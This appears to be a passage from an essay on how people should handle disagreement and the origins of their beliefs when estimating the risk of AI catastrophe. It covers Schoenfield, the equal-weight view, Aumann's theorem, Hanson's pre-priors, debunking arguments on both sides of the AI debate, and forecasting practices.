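Critics can attack the first step by arguing that you should also lose confidence when a belief's origin suggests that it is likely to be false, whether or not it is rational. Schoenfield answers with the example of a perfectly rational man who considers the arguments about God alone in a cave and becomes a believer. He knows that someone equally rational could have become an atheist. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds to expect that his conclusion is true, so the critics' rule would require him to give up his belief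 even though nothing irrelevant influenced him. She concludes that the rule can't be right if permissivism is true. Someone who finds the rule more convincing than permissivism can reject permissivism instead.

People can still violate their own standards, and she thinks this is more likely with beliefs acquired later in life, which have had less time to become consistent with the person's other beliefs. On this view, a researcher whose estimate of AI risk changed when he took a job at 30 has more reason to re-examine it than one whose caution goes back to childhood. This nearly reverses the usual suspicion that childhood influences bias people most.

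Her defence is also less useful for forecasts than for religious belief. It may be rational for one person to put the risk at 0.1% and another at 20%, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Disagreement between equals

According to Vavova, White thinks that any worry about a belief's origins comes from disagreement. Cohen's problem would then be that clever people at Harvard disagreed with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to worry. There could be a similar problem with AI, because everyone alive grew up in a world without machines much cleverer than people. If that makes us all too relaxed or too frightened, comparing one person with another won't reveal it.

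Disagreement can also be a reason to revise a belief. The philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who split a restaurant bill evenly and each calculate the share. One gets $43 and the other $45. Before doing the sum, each would have said that they were equally likely to be right if they disagreed. The disagreement gives neither of them an independent reason to trust their own answer more, so both should become much less confident. Adam Elga defends a general version of this, often called the equal weight view.

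If the median sceptic and the median concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate treated each other as equals, they would have to move from 0.12% and 20% to somewhere in between. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 1.7%. Even if they agreed to give both views equal weight, their answer would therefore differ sixfold depending on which of these two natural methods they used.

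Elga himself raised what Schoenfield calls the "spinelessness worry", that people would have to suspend judgment on almost everything important. He answered that opponents on messy questions rarely count each other as equals, because they also disagree about many related matters. Someone who thinks another person is wrong about how AI works, how companies behave and how governments respond can reasonably doubt that person's judgement about extinction. But on this view, the more things people disagree about, the more excuse they have to ignore each other. Permissivists answer instead that two equals can disagree without either having reasoned badly. That works better for extinction than for a restaurant bill, which has only one rational answer.

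### Aumann's theorem and the accident of birth

According to Aumann's theorem, two perfectly rational people with the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event once their estimates are common knowledge. Estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on indefinitely.

The theorem holds even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other, because a rational person's estimate is evidence. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 50%. Ann reads a report that triples the odds of a catastrophe, so she says 75%. Bob reads an unrelated report that halves the odds, so he says 33%. Each knows that the other started at 50% and can work out how strong the other's report was. Combining the two reports multiplies the original odds by 1.5, so both end up at 60%.

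People with different priors escape the theorem, and Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, tries to close this escape route. He asks what people should think about where their priors came from. To do this he imagines a version of each person who doesn't yet know which prior she will get. The probabilities this imaginary person would assign, both to events in the world and to who gets which prior, are her pre-prior. Hanson's condition for being consistent is

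q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here q is her pre-prior, p is the prior she receives, and E is any event, such as an AI catastrophe. In words, her prior must be what she would have believed if she had started from her pre-prior and then learned which priors everyone had received.

Suppose a genetic coin toss sets two sisters' priors for an AI catastrophe. If it lands heads, Anna gets 20% and Beth gets 1%. If it lands tails, their priors are swapped. Before the toss, Anna's pre-prior is, say, 5%. The toss has nothing to do with AI, so learning that it landed heads should leave her at 5%. Her actual prior of 20% breaks the condition. No other pre-prior would satisfy it, because it would have to equal both her prior after heads, 20%, and her prior after tails, 1%.

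Anna could keep her 20% only if she believed that the coin was more likely to land heads in worlds where AI is dangerous. She would also have to believe that Beth's prior contained no information about AI beyond what was in her own. Beth would need to believe the same about herself. But genes pass to siblings at random, regardless of how dangerous future technology will be. If the sisters accept this, neither can treat her own prior as especially informative. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

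His argument doesn't establish what that prior should be. It also doesn't apply to differences in what people have learned, since he treats those as information. The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. One objection is that the condition is too strict. Most people think that if they had grown up in 1300 they would have believed in witchcraft, even though witches would have been no more real. They accept that their beliefs could have been different without the facts being different, so they fail the condition without seeming irrational.

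That example differs from the sisters' in one way, because a modern person has independent reasons, such as controlled experiments, for trusting modern beliefs more. Hanson allows people to favour their own prior if they have reason to think that the process behind it was more likely to produce true beliefs, and a coin toss gives them no such reason.

### Debunking both sides of the AI debate

A debunking story tries to discredit a belief by describing its cause. One such story is that people who worry about AI enjoy the status and sense of purpose that come with warning about the end of the world. Another is that people who don't worry are protecting their income, career or peace of mind. The table covers three questions about each story.

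| Story | Does the factor track the truth? | Is there support that doesn't depend on it? | Could it discredit the opposite view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people gain status among their peers | No, peers can reward a false alarm | Yes, anyone can examine incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face | Yes, mocking "doomers" brings status in other circles |
| Worried people gain a sense of meaning | No | Some, since AI researchers who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5% | Yes, building AI to cure diseases also feels meaningful |
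| Unworried people want to protect their income | Pay doesn't, but the job may provide inside knowledge | Yes, they can describe how engineers find and fix faults | Yes, safety researchers earn a living from studying the danger |
| Unworried people have careers to defend | Only through what the career taught them | Some, since superforecasters, who are mostly generalists, gave a median of 0.38% | Yes, a safety career is also hard to abandon |
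| Unworried people want comfort | No | Yes, anyone can check how slowly earlier technologies spread | Less clearly, though a person can prefer certain doom to not knowing |

None of these stories is enough to settle which belief is right, since each belief has some support that its critics can examine. The comfort story comes closest to applying to only one side, but even if wishful thinking lowers estimates, we can't correct for it without knowing by how much.

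Some explanations of why people hold a belief are also too flexible to test. If the head of an AI company says the risk is low, critics can say he is protecting his business, and if he says it is high, they can say he is advertising his product's power. If a financial motive could explain either answer, it gives no reason to distrust one more than the other. The claim that working in industry lowers people's estimates is specific enough to test, but AI Impacts' comparison of industry and academia offers it little support.

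### A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old

Frank is 65. In the 1980s he worked on expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules, and he saw the money disappear when the systems disappointed their buyers. Nadia is 25. She was a student when ChatGPT came out, and for her whole adult life AI has done things sooner than people expected. Both have read the same research on AI risk. Frank puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1%, and Nadia puts it at about 14%.

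They could first split their estimates into two cases, one in which AI progress stalls, as it did for Frank, and one in which it continues, as it has for Nadia. The numbers are invented.

| | Frank | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress stalls | 90% | 30% |
| Risk if it stalls | 0.5% | 1% |
| Risk if it continues | 6% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 1.05% | 14.3% |
| Overall risk if both put the chance of a stall at 60% | 2.7% | 8.6% |

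Frank should tell Nadia what he saw in the 1980s, why the expert systems failed, and whether today's AI has the same weaknesses. She should tell him which of today's AI abilities surprised her and why. Anything they can describe becomes shared information, which may change their estimates straight away.

Suppose they do this and still say 90% and 30%. Each should then ask what they would say if they had been born in the other's year. If Frank admits that he would probably say 30%, and Nadia that she would probably say 90%, their birth years explain the difference. But being born in 1961 or 2001 has no bearing on whether AI will stall, so on Hanson's argument neither has a reason to prefer their own figure. Using the midpoint, 60%, is only a convention, but it treats them equally and shrinks the gap from about 13 percentage points to 6.

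Schoenfield might let Frank and Nadia keep their original figures, if the evidence permits either one. But they formed these views as adults, so by her test they should check that the views fit with the rest of what they think. Frank, for example, should ask whether he expects other technologies to stall after one failure in the 1980s, and Nadia whether she expects every fast-growing technology to keep growing.

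The remaining 6 points come mostly from the risk if progress continues, which Frank puts at 6% and Nadia at 20%. This part of the disagreement may have nothing to do with age. They could debate whether people will be able to control very capable AI, and neither should dismiss the other's argument because of the other's age.

### What a forecaster can do

Some suspicions about a belief's origin are too weak to justify giving up the belief but too strong to ignore. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give people a reason to address the suspicion, even if they keep the belief for now. Research on forecasting suggests a few ways to do this.

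A forecaster who works through three or four reference classes can see how much her estimate depends on the one that came to mind first. If one gives 0.5% and another gives 20%, her choice between them matters more than almost anything else in her forecast. The Good Judgment Project taught people to look for reference classes, among other habits, in training that took less than an hour. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using reference classes, and nobody knows whether the benefit extends from geopolitics to P(doom).

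People should also write down an estimate before they hear anyone else's. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times. When the students could see each other's answers, their answers grew more alike and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. Discussion can help more than exchanging numbers alone. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) had more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires answer questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. The average of the answers that just four groups agreed on was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers.

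Those questions had known answers, so the experiments can't show that discussion makes estimates of AI risk more accurate. Writing down a first estimate is still useful, because the forecaster can later see what changed and ask why.
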